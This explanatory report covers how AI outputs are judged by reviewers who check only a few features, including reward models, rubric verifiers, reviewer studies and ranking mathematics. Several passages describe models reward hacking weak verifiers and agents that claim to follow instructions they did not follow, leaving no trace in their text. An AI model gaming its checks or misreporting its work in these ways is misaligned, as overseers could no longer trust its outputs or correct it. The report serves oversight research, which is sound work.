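# Oversight of AI outputs by reviewers who inspect only a few features

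## What does it mean to judge an AI output by a few features?

Overseeing AI outputs means judging the text, code or plans that an AI model produces, either to decide whether to use them or to train the model to produce better ones. The reviewer may be a person or another AI system. A feature is any property that affects how good an output is, and most outputs have more than one. A summary should be accurate, complete and short, while a computer program should run and be readable to other programmers. Reviewers seldom have the time or knowledge to examine every feature of every output, so they judge by some and ignore the rest.

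Suppose a man who takes a drug for high blood pressure has hurt his back, and he asks a chatbot which painkillers he can safely use and for how long. The chatbot replies with three pages. Ten features of that reply matter: factual accuracy, completeness, relevance to his case, safety of the advice, soundness of the reasoning, honesty about what is uncertain, clarity, brevity, tone and layout. The reply also contains forty factual claims about doses, side effects, interactions and the like. Two are false. One gives a maximum daily dose that is too high, and the other lists a painkiller as harmless when it interacts with his blood-pressure drug. The reviewer has fifteen minutes, enough to judge two features of the whole reply with some care or to look up five of the claims.

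Suppose the reviewer picks completeness and clarity. Those are the checked features, which the judgement depends on, and the other eight are unchecked. The same reviewer might well reach a different verdict with a free week and the man's medical record. The intended value of the reply is the verdict that the people in charge would reach if they examined everything relevant. Xing (2026) uses nearly the same notion, called "deliberative reward", in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, a mathematical study of human comparisons.

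### From a judgement to a training signal

A clinic that reviews the reply may only want to know whether to publish it. AI developers mostly want judgements for training, and the standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the method into three steps, a pattern set by OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions and answer questions. Next they show reviewers a prompt with competing replies, record which reply each reviewer prefers, and use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a reply and outputs a single number. In the last step, the language model writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

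Developers use a reward model so that no human needs to read the replies in that last step. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), an account of Google DeepMind's safety plans, describes the reward model as a cheap approximation of an expensive signal. Developers have a fixed budget for supervision and want it to cover far more replies than reviewers can read.

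Getting from choices to numbers takes an assumption about how the choices arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. Each reply has a hidden score r, and the chance that a reviewer prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The log odds that a reviewer chooses reply A over reply B equal the difference in their scores, r(A) − r(B). If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being chosen. If A leads by one point, the chance is 73%, and if it leads by two, 88%. Adding ten points to every score leaves these probabilities the same. Developers train the reward model by adjusting it until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the current scores give to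 the reviewer's actual choice. The penalty is about 0.31 if the preferred reply scores one point higher than its rival, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower.

Reviewers might compare the painkiller reply (A) with a reply (B) that is shorter and less orderly but gets the dose and the interaction right. Reviewers who have time to check only completeness and clarity choose A in 73 cases out of 100, so the reward model learns to score A about one point above B. Reviewers who examined everything might choose B in 88 cases out of 100, in which case the intended score for B would be two points above A's. The recorded choices don't reveal this discrepancy because they don't include the reviewers' reasons. Shah and colleagues point out that a comparison yields at most about one bit of information, however much thought went into it.

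The reward model's output is a proxy reward, a score that the language model trains on in place of the intended value. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats this score as a summary of whatever aspects of a reply the reviewers happened to use when judging the kinds of reply in the sample. If reviewers split evenly between two replies, the replies may be about equally good, or one may be much better in a way that takes work to notice. Xing shows that the Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small gap in value. Xing adds an attention multiplier to distinguish them in theory.

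Developers can also score a reply without comparing it to others. They write a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for a given prompt. A verifier, usually an AI reviewer, decides which criteria the reply meets. The weighted share of criteria met is the proxy reward.

### Three ways to miss a fault

A bad reply can earn a good mark if it fails on a feature that reviewers aren't told to check. Suppose the clinic's instructions cover nine of the ten features but omit relevance to the patient's case. A conscientious reviewer could follow them for a month and still give full marks to advice that suits a healthy thirty-year-old but not the patient. When reviewers simply compare replies, there may be no written list, and their habits determine which features they check.

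A reviewer can also misjudge a feature that is on the list. For example, a reviewer who is checking accuracy may read a confident but wrong paragraph about the maximum dose and believe it. AI verifiers make a similar mistake when a criterion has two parts, such as a dose limit and a warning about kidney damage, and they give credit for a reply that has only the dose limit.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured these two failures separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). To find misjudgements, they gave the same replies and rubrics to a panel of three stronger AI models and looked for criteria that only the training verifier had credited. To find omissions, they compared strong judges that used the rubric with strong judges that rated overall quality without it. They found both failures. A better verifier removed much of the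 misjudgement, but the judges with the rubric still preferred the trained model's replies, while the judges without it preferred those of the model before training.

The remaining possibility is that the reviewer never looks at the faulty part. Accuracy is on the list, and the reviewer makes no mistakes about the claims they check, but they check only five of the forty. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) uses this example, with two of the forty claims false. If the reviewer picks the five at random, the chance of missing both false claims is (35 × 34)/(40 × 39), or about 76%. The paper's model assumes perfect checking of every sampled claim, so the 76% comes entirely from claims the reviewer didn't check, and real reviewers would do somewhat worse.

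All three cases end with a high score on a reply that could harm the man who asked, but they need different fixes. Making ten checks instead of five would cut the chance of missing both false claims to 56%, but it would not catch advice meant for somebody else. Adding more criteria does not help a verifier that cannot tell whether a reply meets them.

### Ranking outputs and training on the score

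How much harm it does to ignore features depends on how the judgement is used. Suppose a health service collects replies to the painkiller question from eight different models, and a reviewer ranks them on completeness and clarity. The ranking ignores eight other features, but the replies were produced without regard to how the reviewer would rank them. If models that write clearly also tend to get their doses right, the ranking will be roughly correct. Where it is wrong, the health service has picked one worse reply, which a second review can correct.

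Training removes this protection. The learning algorithm moves the model towards whatever raises the score, and if completeness raises it, so do additional claims, whether or not they are true. The ranking was useful because clear writing went with correct doses, but that link can weaken or break as the model changes. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without raising the intended value, or while lowering it. Unlike a ranking error, which affects only the replies ranked, a habit learned in training can appear in any later reply.

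Mahmoud and colleagues compared two AI verifiers with a stronger panel of AI models. They first tested GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, on medical replies from a model that had not yet trained on its scores. It agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria, and about 10% of its verdicts gave credit where the panel gave none. That might be enough for a rough ranking. When the researchers used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier in training, its scores climbed steeply, while the panel's scores for the same replies rose much less and then levelled off. When they instead used GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model that had agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria, the two sets of scores stayed close together. The panel's members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, so the panel is a reasonable standard, though not a final one.

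Best-of-N sampling falls between ranking and training. A model writes N replies and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This slightly favours replies that the score overrates, but it doesn't change the model. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning moves a model's behaviour much further from its starting point. It can lead the model to produce kinds of reply that no reviewer compared, so the reward model's scores for them are extrapolations.

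### Why the limit persists as models improve

Expert review is expensive, and the most useful outputs are often the most expensive to review. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI that drafts legal contracts of several thousand pages. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify that one such contract does what the client wanted, so even a single label would cost too much. Ordinary preference data is also expensive. Lambert treats a contract of about $500,000 with a data vendor, delivered over six weeks, as one of the smaller ones, and expects buyers to throw out a good part of the early batches.

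Meanwhile, AI replies have grown longer. Lambert compares two answers to a question about sleeping better. The one in the style of an early language model is a single sentence with three pieces of advice. The modern one has a stated goal, two lists with six items in total, a rule of thumb and a note on when to see a clinician. People may prefer the modern answer, and it may well be better, but a reviewer has more to check in the same time.

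Better models also make fewer mistakes, which makes their replies safer for users. But a reviewer who checks only a few claims is then more likely to miss the mistakes that remain. If ten of the forty claims in the painkiller reply were false, a random check of five would miss all ten about 22% of the time. If only two were false, it would miss both about 76% of the time.

Developers already rely heavily on AI reviewers, which are cheap and do not get tired. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgements have more noise and less bias than AI judgements. Noise averages out over many labels, but a shared bias does not. For example, several studies that Lambert cites found that AI reviewers favour replies written in their own style, and collecting more labels from the same reviewer would not correct this. Shah and colleagues expect cheap AI judges to be less accurate than expensive oversight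 and usually weaker than the systems they judge. They put more hope in debate, where a second AI points the human reviewer to the few lines that look wrong.

Stronger AI reviewers narrow the gap. In tests by Mahmoud and colleagues, the rate of wrongly credited criteria on medical replies fell from 37% with the weakest verifier, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to 4% with GPT-5. GPT-OSS-120B came close to GPT-5, but it costs substantially more to run than GPT-4o-mini. The researchers say this difference in cost is part of why weak verifiers remain common.

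Scalable oversight is the search for methods that can still judge AI actions when the AI is very capable. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Shlegeris (2024) argued that the more central case is one where people could understand any particular action if they spent long enough on it, but the AI takes a great many actions and each would take too long to review. Discussions of scalable oversight often start instead from actions a human could not judge at all.

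The painkiller reply is a case of this kind. A pharmacist could check all forty claims, but at three minutes each that would take two hours. Ten thousand training replies would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of one person's work. Checking only five claims per reply would reduce this to 2,500 hours. According to Shlegeris, the budget per action determines how subtle a fault can be before reviewers miss it, and a technique is worth using if it gives the same quality of judgement for less human time. The post also describes two ways oversight can fall short even when each judgement is good enough. Throughput is too low if the budget doesn't cover enough judgements. Judgements can also arrive too late, a latency problem that leaves AI agents waiting for approval or makes a model in continuous training learn less well from the delayed labels.

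Shlegeris grants that a project's entire budget would not be enough to judge some very subtle actions, and for those it makes no difference whether one says "too expensive" or "impossible". The argument applies best to unread claims. It applies less well to the missing list item, because a reviewer with more time may go through the same list more thoroughly. It also raises the question of how to spend the time available. If larger models can learn from fewer examples, developers may do better with far fewer and far more careful judgements than they now collect. In 2,500 hours, the pharmacist could check five claims in each of 10,000 replies, or all forty claims in each of 1,250.

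## What do human and automated reviewers actually look at?

The painkiller reviewer's choice to check completeness and clarity was invented for illustration. Most of the evidence on what real reviewers check comes from two kinds of study. In one, researchers search records of reviewers' choices for features that predict which output they preferred. In the other, researchers give people faulty AI work and watch what they do with it. A few researchers have run a stricter test, in which they change only one feature of an output and see whether the verdict changes.

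### Features that predict people's choices

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, analysed seven widely used collections of human preferences. They first convert each reply into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one reply's embedding from its rival's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then has to describe each difference using, on average, only four of 32 available features. A language model puts a name to each feature after reading examples, and the researchers test the name on 300 fresh pairs. Finally, they estimate how well each feature predicts the winner:

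P(A preferred to B) = σ(a + b·z + g·ℓ)

Here z is how much more of the feature A has than B, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ is the S-shaped curve that the Bradley–Terry model also uses. The coefficient b is the feature's effect on the log odds when length stays the same. Singhal and colleagues studied length in reward models in 2023. People's preference for longer replies is now well known, so Movva and colleagues control for it to see what else matters.

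On average, the sparse features recovered 67% of the predictive power, measured by AUC, of a reward model trained on the same choices. The features scored 0.672 and the reward model 0.766, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* applies the same kind of analysis to six datasets and reports that five to ten concepts per dataset account for much of the signal.

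In every dataset, people preferred direct, on-topic answers and liked structured formatting better than prose. Most other preferences were specific to particular datasets. The table gives some of the larger effects Movva and colleagues found, as changes in a reply's chance of being chosen.

| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (votes on a public website) | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
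| LMArena | Refusal of the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) | Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer | −14 |
| PRISM (contentious topics) | No personal opinion on a controversial question | −14 |
| Community Alignment (value-laden topics) | Direct, on-topic answer | +36 |
| Community Alignment | Paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasis on sustainability | −34 |
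| Reddit (upvotes) | Definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |

The researchers chose the number four when they set up the autoencoder, so it isn't evidence that people judge by only four features. Still, a short description works well, because allowing more features made the descriptions more redundant and barely improved prediction. The 67% is also a share of what a reward model can predict, and reward models predict these choices only moderately well. If one reviewer cares about drug interactions and another about tone, a model fitted to everyone's choices may treat much of that difference as noise. Reviewers differed even over layout. Movva and colleagues found that most Community Alignment reviewers favoured lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

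The simple features recovered 93% of the reward model's advantage over guessing on LMArena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. Many of the HH-RLHF choices depend on something else, and Movva and colleagues suggest that part of it may be whether a reply is correct for its particular prompt, which their features capture poorly.

A feature's name can also mislead. Three quarters of the Community Alignment reviewers place themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism is unlikely to explain the 34-point penalty on sustainability. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked, so the reviewers were probably judging relevance. A reward model trained on their choices could still learn to penalise sustainability where it is relevant.

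The penalty for refusals on LMArena has a different explanation. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which uses the site's earlier name, explains that visitors type any prompt they like, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, with no grading rubric. Someone who has asked for something harmful may well notice that one model refused, and vote for the other for that reason. Movva and colleagues confirmed that the strongest cases were correct refusals of toxic requests, often paired with unsafe answers. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) likewise found roughly no preference for less harmful replies in arena votes. These voters may have seen the safety problem and not minded, but their votes would look the same if they had not looked for it.

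The distinction matters less for training, because a reward model can learn a pattern whatever caused it. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the LMArena votes, and it scored 8.9% on a safety test where guessing scores 25%. After they reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, the score rose to 46.2%, and performance on other skills held up.

Written explanations from some Community Alignment reviewers give some direct evidence that the features reflect what people had in mind. The autoencoder's input did not include these explanations. In 60.4% of 5,000 cases, the stated reason matched at least one of the features active for that pair, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from the inactive ones. This supports the interpretation but doesn't prove it, because people are not always good at reporting their own reasons.

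None of this evidence shows whether reviewers check facts. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because correctness might dominate those choices and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025), which kept many technical questions, found that Chatbot Arena voters strongly prefer clear, thorough, accurate and concise answers. It attributes this partly to the technical subjects and partly to the weak models in the sample. Voters can reject a plainly wrong answer without much checking, so their preference for accuracy is weak evidence that they would catch an error when two polished replies differ only in the maximum dose they give.

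Recorded choices can also reveal a preference only where the replies differ. PRISM and Community Alignment both told reviewers to start conversations about values. PRISM's replies came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment had one model write four replies with deliberately diverse values, and these differed mainly in content. If both painkiller replies omit the interaction with the man's blood-pressure drug, even a perfect reviewer's choice between them can't reveal that omission.

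Asking more reviewers helps only if they miss different things. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a dataset in which three to five people, who were encouraged to search the internet, scored each pair of responses. The developers averaged the three scores that agreed most closely, but dropped the pair if even those differed by more than two points, since that suggested the task was very subjective or some reviewers had missed something important. Suppose four reviewers overlook the false dose and give the same score, while a fifth looks it up and gives a very different one. The three closest scores all come from people who missed the error, so the pair enters the dataset with a wrong label on which all three agree.

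### Watching people check AI work

Researchers who plant a fault know what reviewers should find and can follow how they look for it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each. A coding agent wrote the code, and the participant decided when it was ready to hand over. Two programs were correct, two visibly failed the supplied checks, and two had a silent defect, meaning that they passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

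Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results. In 65 of the tasks they did at least one check beyond the compulsory ones, so simple inaction does not explain the failures. The extra checks were generic in 23 tasks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. In 40 tasks they addressed a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect.

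One task was a billing program that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example or running a sensible test of cancelled charges would not necessarily reveal the bug. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. A participant could test the program several times, with some care, and never try that combination.

In nine of the 43 failures, the participant had produced evidence that revealed the defect. In five of these the participant misread the evidence, and in four the participant recognised the defect but failed to fix it. In the other 34, no such evidence appeared. So most of these participants had never examined the part of the program's behaviour that was wrong, and relied on the passing checks instead. One participant explained that after the tests and the supplied check passed, "I assumed the solution was correct."

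Participants were almost as confident when they failed as when they succeeded. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures. In the first round of three tasks, their average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the silent defect and 4.12 when they had not. Their ratings of their own thoroughness differed somewhat more, averaging 4.14 for defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed. They also spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they succeeded. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

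People can change what they check. After the first round, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed. In the second round, participants made extra checks about as often as before (92% of tasks in the first round, 91% in the second), but the share of tasks in which they produced revealing evidence rose from 42% to 57%, and the share they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain part of this. Participants also seemed to pay closer attention for a short time after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The 1 in 11 figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people.

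The overall success rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Participants caught 75% of the billing defects and 8% of those in the hardest task. The record of what participants examined is also incomplete, because people can read and think about code without pressing a key. In two tasks, participants found the defect by reading and editing the code, without a targeted test, and others may have read just as closely and found nothing. Still, the study comes closer than any set of recorded preferences to distinguishing parts of the output that nobody examined from parts that someone examined and misjudged.

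In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) concluded that evaluators of written answers rewarded length and the number of references, often without regard to whether the references were relevant or real. Three evaluators assessed answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat in three rounds of ten, seven and six prompts. Two analysts assessed the same answers before reading the evaluators' comments. In one case, Gemini correctly stated that a UNESCO charter named in the question did not exist, then listed changes that UNESCO had made in the same field. Oliveira and colleagues regard that list as misleading speculation, but none of the evaluators reported it.

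The analysts also found that evaluators mixed up separate criteria. An evaluator might justify a correctness score by citing depth, or base a relevance score on consistency. When an answer to a question about train times included no actual timetable, one evaluator gave it the lowest possible score for relevance. Another made the same complaint but gave a middling score, and the third gave full marks without comment. If this is typical, a form with a dozen criteria may yield far fewer than a dozen separate judgements.

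The study is small, and all the evaluators and analysts belonged to the research team. The researchers did not vary length on its own, so longer answers may have scored higher partly because they were more useful. Some of the criteria overlap in meaning, so the scoring form may be partly responsible for evaluators confusing them. Planting a fault would help here too. If researchers changed one date in an otherwise sound answer, only the correctness score should fall. If the clarity and depth scores also fell, or if no score changed, the evaluators would not be judging the criteria separately.

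Professional experience doesn't remove such habits. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite studies in which users took fluent style or the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. They also cite a study of experienced developers who assumed that a coding agent would do what its plan described, and that code was correct if it passed its unit tests. These are reasonable first guesses that take little effort, but they cause problems when the reviewer checks nothing else.

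### Features that leave no mark on the text

Reviewers cannot see some features, however carefully they read the output. The painkiller reply might state that the chatbot consulted a drug-interaction database, and the sentence would look the same if it had not. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, studied this problem in AI agents told how to do a job, for example to open each file individually. Many agreed and then processed all the files with a single command. A log of each agent's actions shows whether it followed the instructions.

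Nine non-expert raters saw only the agents' text for 29 matched pairs of sessions and had to distinguish genuine compliance from partial and false compliance. Shin excluded a tenth rater, who had information about the agents' tool use. The nine raters' agreement was slight, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.130, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The agent had genuinely complied in 15 of the 29 cases, and the majority of raters recognised none of them. This result doesn't measure how well the raters detected false compliance.

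That result is too bad to be guessing. If the majority verdict had been a random pick from three labels, it would have been right about five times in 15, and the chance of no correct verdicts would have been roughly 0.2%. The raters must have been reluctant to call a session compliant, perhaps because the task made them suspicious. The figure therefore reflects that reluctance as well as what raters cannot see in the text.

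Six AI judges did better on the same cases, averaging 40–53% with a best result of 60%. A judge that answered "compliant" every time would have scored 52% (15 out of 29), so most of the AI judges may have learned little from the text either. Shin instead compares their scores with 33%, the rate for random guessing among three labels. Automatic scoring of the action logs was at least 95% accurate. Shin argues from information theory that no reader, human or AI, can recover from a text what the text does not reflect. This is true of actions that leave no trace in the wording, but the argument doesn't show how many actions are like that. Giving the same raters the logs would show how much of their failure came from missing information and how much from their suspicion.

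### AI reviewers and accounts of the work

AI reviewers often receive an answer together with an account of how another model produced it. The account may include a claim that the model checked every requirement, but the claim is not evidence that it did. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these accounts affect the reviewer's verdict when the answer and the evidence stay the same.

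Each of the 19 test items asked for a restaurant that met several requirements, such as a low price, good food and good service. The AI reviewer saw the candidates, short excerpts from customer reviews and a recommendation, which was either correct or broke exactly one requirement. The excerpt that exposed the error was always visible. The researchers varied the explanation that came with the recommendation across four levels. The first level had no explanation, the second had a four-step summary, and the third went through every requirement. The fourth added an explicit claim to have verified one particular requirement, which was false whenever the recommendation was wrong. Five AI reviewers produced 4,551 usable judgements over repeated runs.

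A confident account did not make the AI reviewers in this test gullible, though many developers worry that it will. The reviewers rejected at least 99% of the wrong recommendations at every level, and nearly always named the requirement that the restaurant failed. But they wrongly rejected 60% of the correct recommendations when given either of the two longest accounts, up from 39% without an account.

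Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates two reasons why a reviewer's error rate might change. Let H be the share of wrong answers that the reviewer rejects and F the share of correct answers that it rejects. Let z convert each share into a position on the standard bell curve. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The first quantity, d′, measures how well the reviewer tells wrong answers from correct ones. The second, c, is the threshold for rejection, and a more negative value means the reviewer rejects more readily. After a standard correction for shares close to 0 or 100%, d′ was 2.42 without an account and 2.68 with the longest one, while c moved from −0.94 to −1.58. The reviewers therefore rejected answers more readily with the longest account, with no measured loss in their ability to tell wrong answers from correct ones. But they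 caught almost every error throughout, so the test could not have detected a small loss.

The effect varied widely among the five. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%, and reported almost the same confidence whether it was right or wrong. Google's Gemma 3 27B went from 37% to 58%, and MiniMax M2.5 from 53% to 75%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 changed much less. One went from 22% to 30% and the other from 26% to 37%, though Chen and colleagues do not say which was which, and neither trend was statistically distinguishable from zero.

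In the basic version, the customer excerpts didn't include restaurant names, and about 60% of the reasons given for wrong rejections were that the reviewer couldn't tell which restaurant an excerpt described. When Chen and colleagues added the names, reviewers stopped giving that reason and wrong rejections fell sharply, with Qwen's rate for the longest account dropping from 96% to 65%. But longer accounts still led to more rejections in the three susceptible models. In many of the remaining reasons, the reviewer treated a requirement as failed when no excerpt confirmed it.

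The account counts as a checked feature in this experiment because the verdicts changed with it while everything else stayed fixed. It is less clear what about the account mattered, since the more detailed versions were longer and also claimed more checking. Chen and colleagues point out that the longest version did no more harm than the second longest, which suggests that length isn't the whole explanation. A padded account of the same length that claimed no checks would be a cleaner test. The experiment also used only 19 restaurant questions, and harder errors might make reviewers gullible even though these did not.

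### Shortcut or fair sign of quality?

A reviewer with fifteen minutes may judge quite well by favouring a tidy layout or a long list of references, if replies with those features really are better. A reviewer may also check the facts first and use layout to decide close cases. Layout would then predict many choices even though the reviewer put accuracy first.

An experiment on the painkiller reply could separate these possibilities. Researchers would write four versions that differ only in layout (tidy or plain) and maximum dose (correct or false). If reviewers prefer the tidy layout whatever the dose, they aren't checking accuracy. If they always choose the correct dose over the false one, and prefer the tidy layout when the doses match, they are checking accuracy and using layout to break ties. To find out whether a tidy layout is a fair sign of quality, pharmacists would have to check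 every claim in a random sample of tidy and plain replies from the same model and count the errors in each.

Reviewers who accept the false dose need a follow-up. The researchers could point them to the sentence that contains it and ask for a second verdict. Reviewers who now reject the reply had probably not examined that sentence closely the first time. Those who still accept the reply either believe the dose is right or don't think it matters, and the researchers would have to ask them which.

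## How accurate is a ranking based on a few features?

A simple model shows how well a reviewer who reads only completeness and clarity can rank replies. Take a fixed set of replies, all written before anyone decided how to rank them. Give each reply a mark on each of ten features, and define its intended value as a weighted sum of the marks:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀

Here x₁ is the reply's mark on the first feature and w₁ is how much that feature matters. The reviewer reads only k of the ten features, adds up those marks with the same weights, and ranks the replies by this partial score, S. For now, we assume the reviewer reads those k features without error.

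### The chance of ordering a pair correctly

Everything depends on ρ, the correlation between the partial score and the full one. It is 0 if the partial score is useless as a guide to the full score and 1 if the two always agree. Hogarth and Karelaia (2004), in *Ignoring information in binary choice with continuous variables*, studied this problem for a person who compares two options on a single measurement. They assume that both quantities follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, and rescale each to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then

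V = ρS + e

where e is the part of the full score that the partial score doesn't predict. It is independent of S and has variance 1 − ρ². The reviewer prefers the reply with the higher S, and is right if it also has the higher V. If the two partial scores differ by d standard deviations, the chance of being right is

Φ( ρd / √(2(1 − ρ²)) )

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. With ρ = 0.45, a gap of one standard deviation gives the reviewer a 64% chance of being right, and a gap of three gives 86%.

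To get the accuracy over all pairs, Hogarth and Karelaia average over every possible gap. Their double integral simplifies to

P(correct order) = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

The formula follows from plotting each pair of replies as a point on a plane, with the difference in S as the horizontal position and the difference in e as the vertical position. The two differences are normal and independent, with the same spread on both axes, so the points scatter equally in all directions from the centre. The reviewer prefers reply A whenever the point lies to the right of the vertical axis. Reply A is better whenever the point lies on one side of another line through the centre, which makes an angle of arccos(ρ) with the vertical axis. The reviewer is wrong about the pairs in the two wedges between these lines, which cover arccos(ρ)/π of the full circle. Subtracting that share from 1 gives the formula.

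The cases below illustrate the formula and are not measurements of real AI outputs. All the features have the same spread, and they are independent except in the last two rows.

| What the reviewer reads, out of ten features | ρ | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Two, all weights equal | 0.45 | 65% |
| Five, all weights equal | 0.71 | 75% |
| Eight, all weights equal | 0.89 | 85% |
| The most important one, each weight half the one before | 0.87 | 83% |
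| The two most important, each weight half the one before | 0.97 | 92% |
| Two, all weights equal, features correlated at +0.3 | 0.75 | 77% |
| Two, all weights equal, features correlated at −0.1 | 0.15 | 55% |

If a reply's value depends on ten independent, equally weighted features and the reviewer reads k of them, the correlation ρ between the reviewer's score and the true value is √(k/10). A reviewer who reads nine features therefore still orders about one pair of replies in ten wrongly. Most of these mistakes matter little, because the replies in wrongly ordered pairs differ in value, on average, by less than a quarter as much as those in correctly ordered pairs. When the reviewer reads only two features, they differ by 70% as much, so many of the mistakes involve replies that differ substantially.

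When the weights are unequal, accuracy depends heavily on which features the reviewer reads. If each of ten features has half the weight of the one before, a reviewer who reads only the top feature orders more pairs correctly than one who reads any seven of ten equally weighted features. A reviewer who reads the other nine and skips the top one orders only 67% of pairs correctly. If safety has the most weight, a long checklist that omits it could therefore do worse than a single question about safety.

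Misreading a feature also lowers accuracy. Suppose the reviewer reads two of ten equal features in a hurry, and the hurried marks correlate at 0.7 with the marks a careful reading would give. If the mistakes are unrelated to the other features, the two correlations multiply, so ρ falls from 0.45 to 0.31 and accuracy falls from 65% to 60%.

### Features that go together and features that trade off

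When features correlate positively, the features a reviewer reads also give some information about the unread ones. A correlation of +0.3 between every pair of features raises accuracy from 65% to 77% without any extra reading.

A correlation of −0.1 is close to −1/9, the lowest value that ten features can all share, although it looks negligible. At −1/9, losses on the other features would exactly cancel any gain on one, so all replies would have the same total. At −0.1, a reviewer who reads two features picks the better reply barely more often than a coin toss would, and one who reads eight picks it only 67% of the time. The spread in total value is also about a third of what it would be if the features were independent, so each mistake loses less value.

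In *Escaping the Tyranny of Choice*, Fasolo, McClelland and Todd (2005) simulated how many attributes a shopper must look at to choose well. Their simulated consumer chose from 21 products, picking the one that looked best on one to five of six attributes. They called a choice good if it fell short of the best product by no more than 10% of the gap between the best and the worst. They ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of attribute weights and correlations. If the attributes correlated at +0.5, looking at one or two was enough for a good choice. If the correlations were negative but some attributes mattered much more than others, the most important one was still enough. If the correlations were negative and the weights equal, the consumer had to look at five of the six.

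Fasolo and colleagues also used data on real digital cameras recommended by a shopping website in 2002. The correlations between the cameras' attributes averaged about zero, but some were strongly positive and others strongly negative. With equal weights, the consumer again needed five attributes. An average correlation near zero would also be poor evidence that checking two features of AI replies is enough, because completeness might correlate positively with relevance but strongly negatively with brevity.

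### Deciding on the first difference

People often compare options without adding up scores for their features. One rule that works this way is take-the-best, which the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein studied in the 1990s. The reviewer starts with a list of features, ordered by how often each one picks out the better option when the options differ on it. The reviewer goes down the list, stops at the first feature on which the two options differ, and chooses the option that does better on it. If the options don't differ on any feature, the reviewer guesses. *One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) uses its title as the name for all rules that decide on a single reason.

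Such a rule can reproduce the full ranking exactly. Suppose four yes-or-no features matter in the painkiller reply, with these weights: safe advice 8, relevance to the patient 4, completeness 2 and clear layout 1. A reply that is safe but fails on everything else scores 8, while an unsafe reply with all the other features scores 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. Each weight is larger than the sum of the weights after it, so the first feature on which two replies differ always determines which has the higher total. Psychologists call such weights noncompensatory. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020) uses this equivalence to turn take-the-best into a set of regression weights, each a fixed multiple of the next.

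The rule also reduces how much reviewers have to read. The four features distinguish 16 kinds of reply, which form 120 pairs. Reviewers can rank 64 of these pairs by safety alone, and another 32 by then checking relevance.

If all four features have a weight of 1, the safe reply that fails on everything else scores 1 and the unsafe reply with the other three features scores 3, but take-the-best still prefers the safe one. Of the 120 pairs, 93 have different totals, and the rule ranks 84 of those correctly and nine incorrectly. It is usually right because the reply that wins on the first difference is already one point ahead, and the remaining features often split evenly. The rule also declares a winner in the 27 pairs whose totals are equal.

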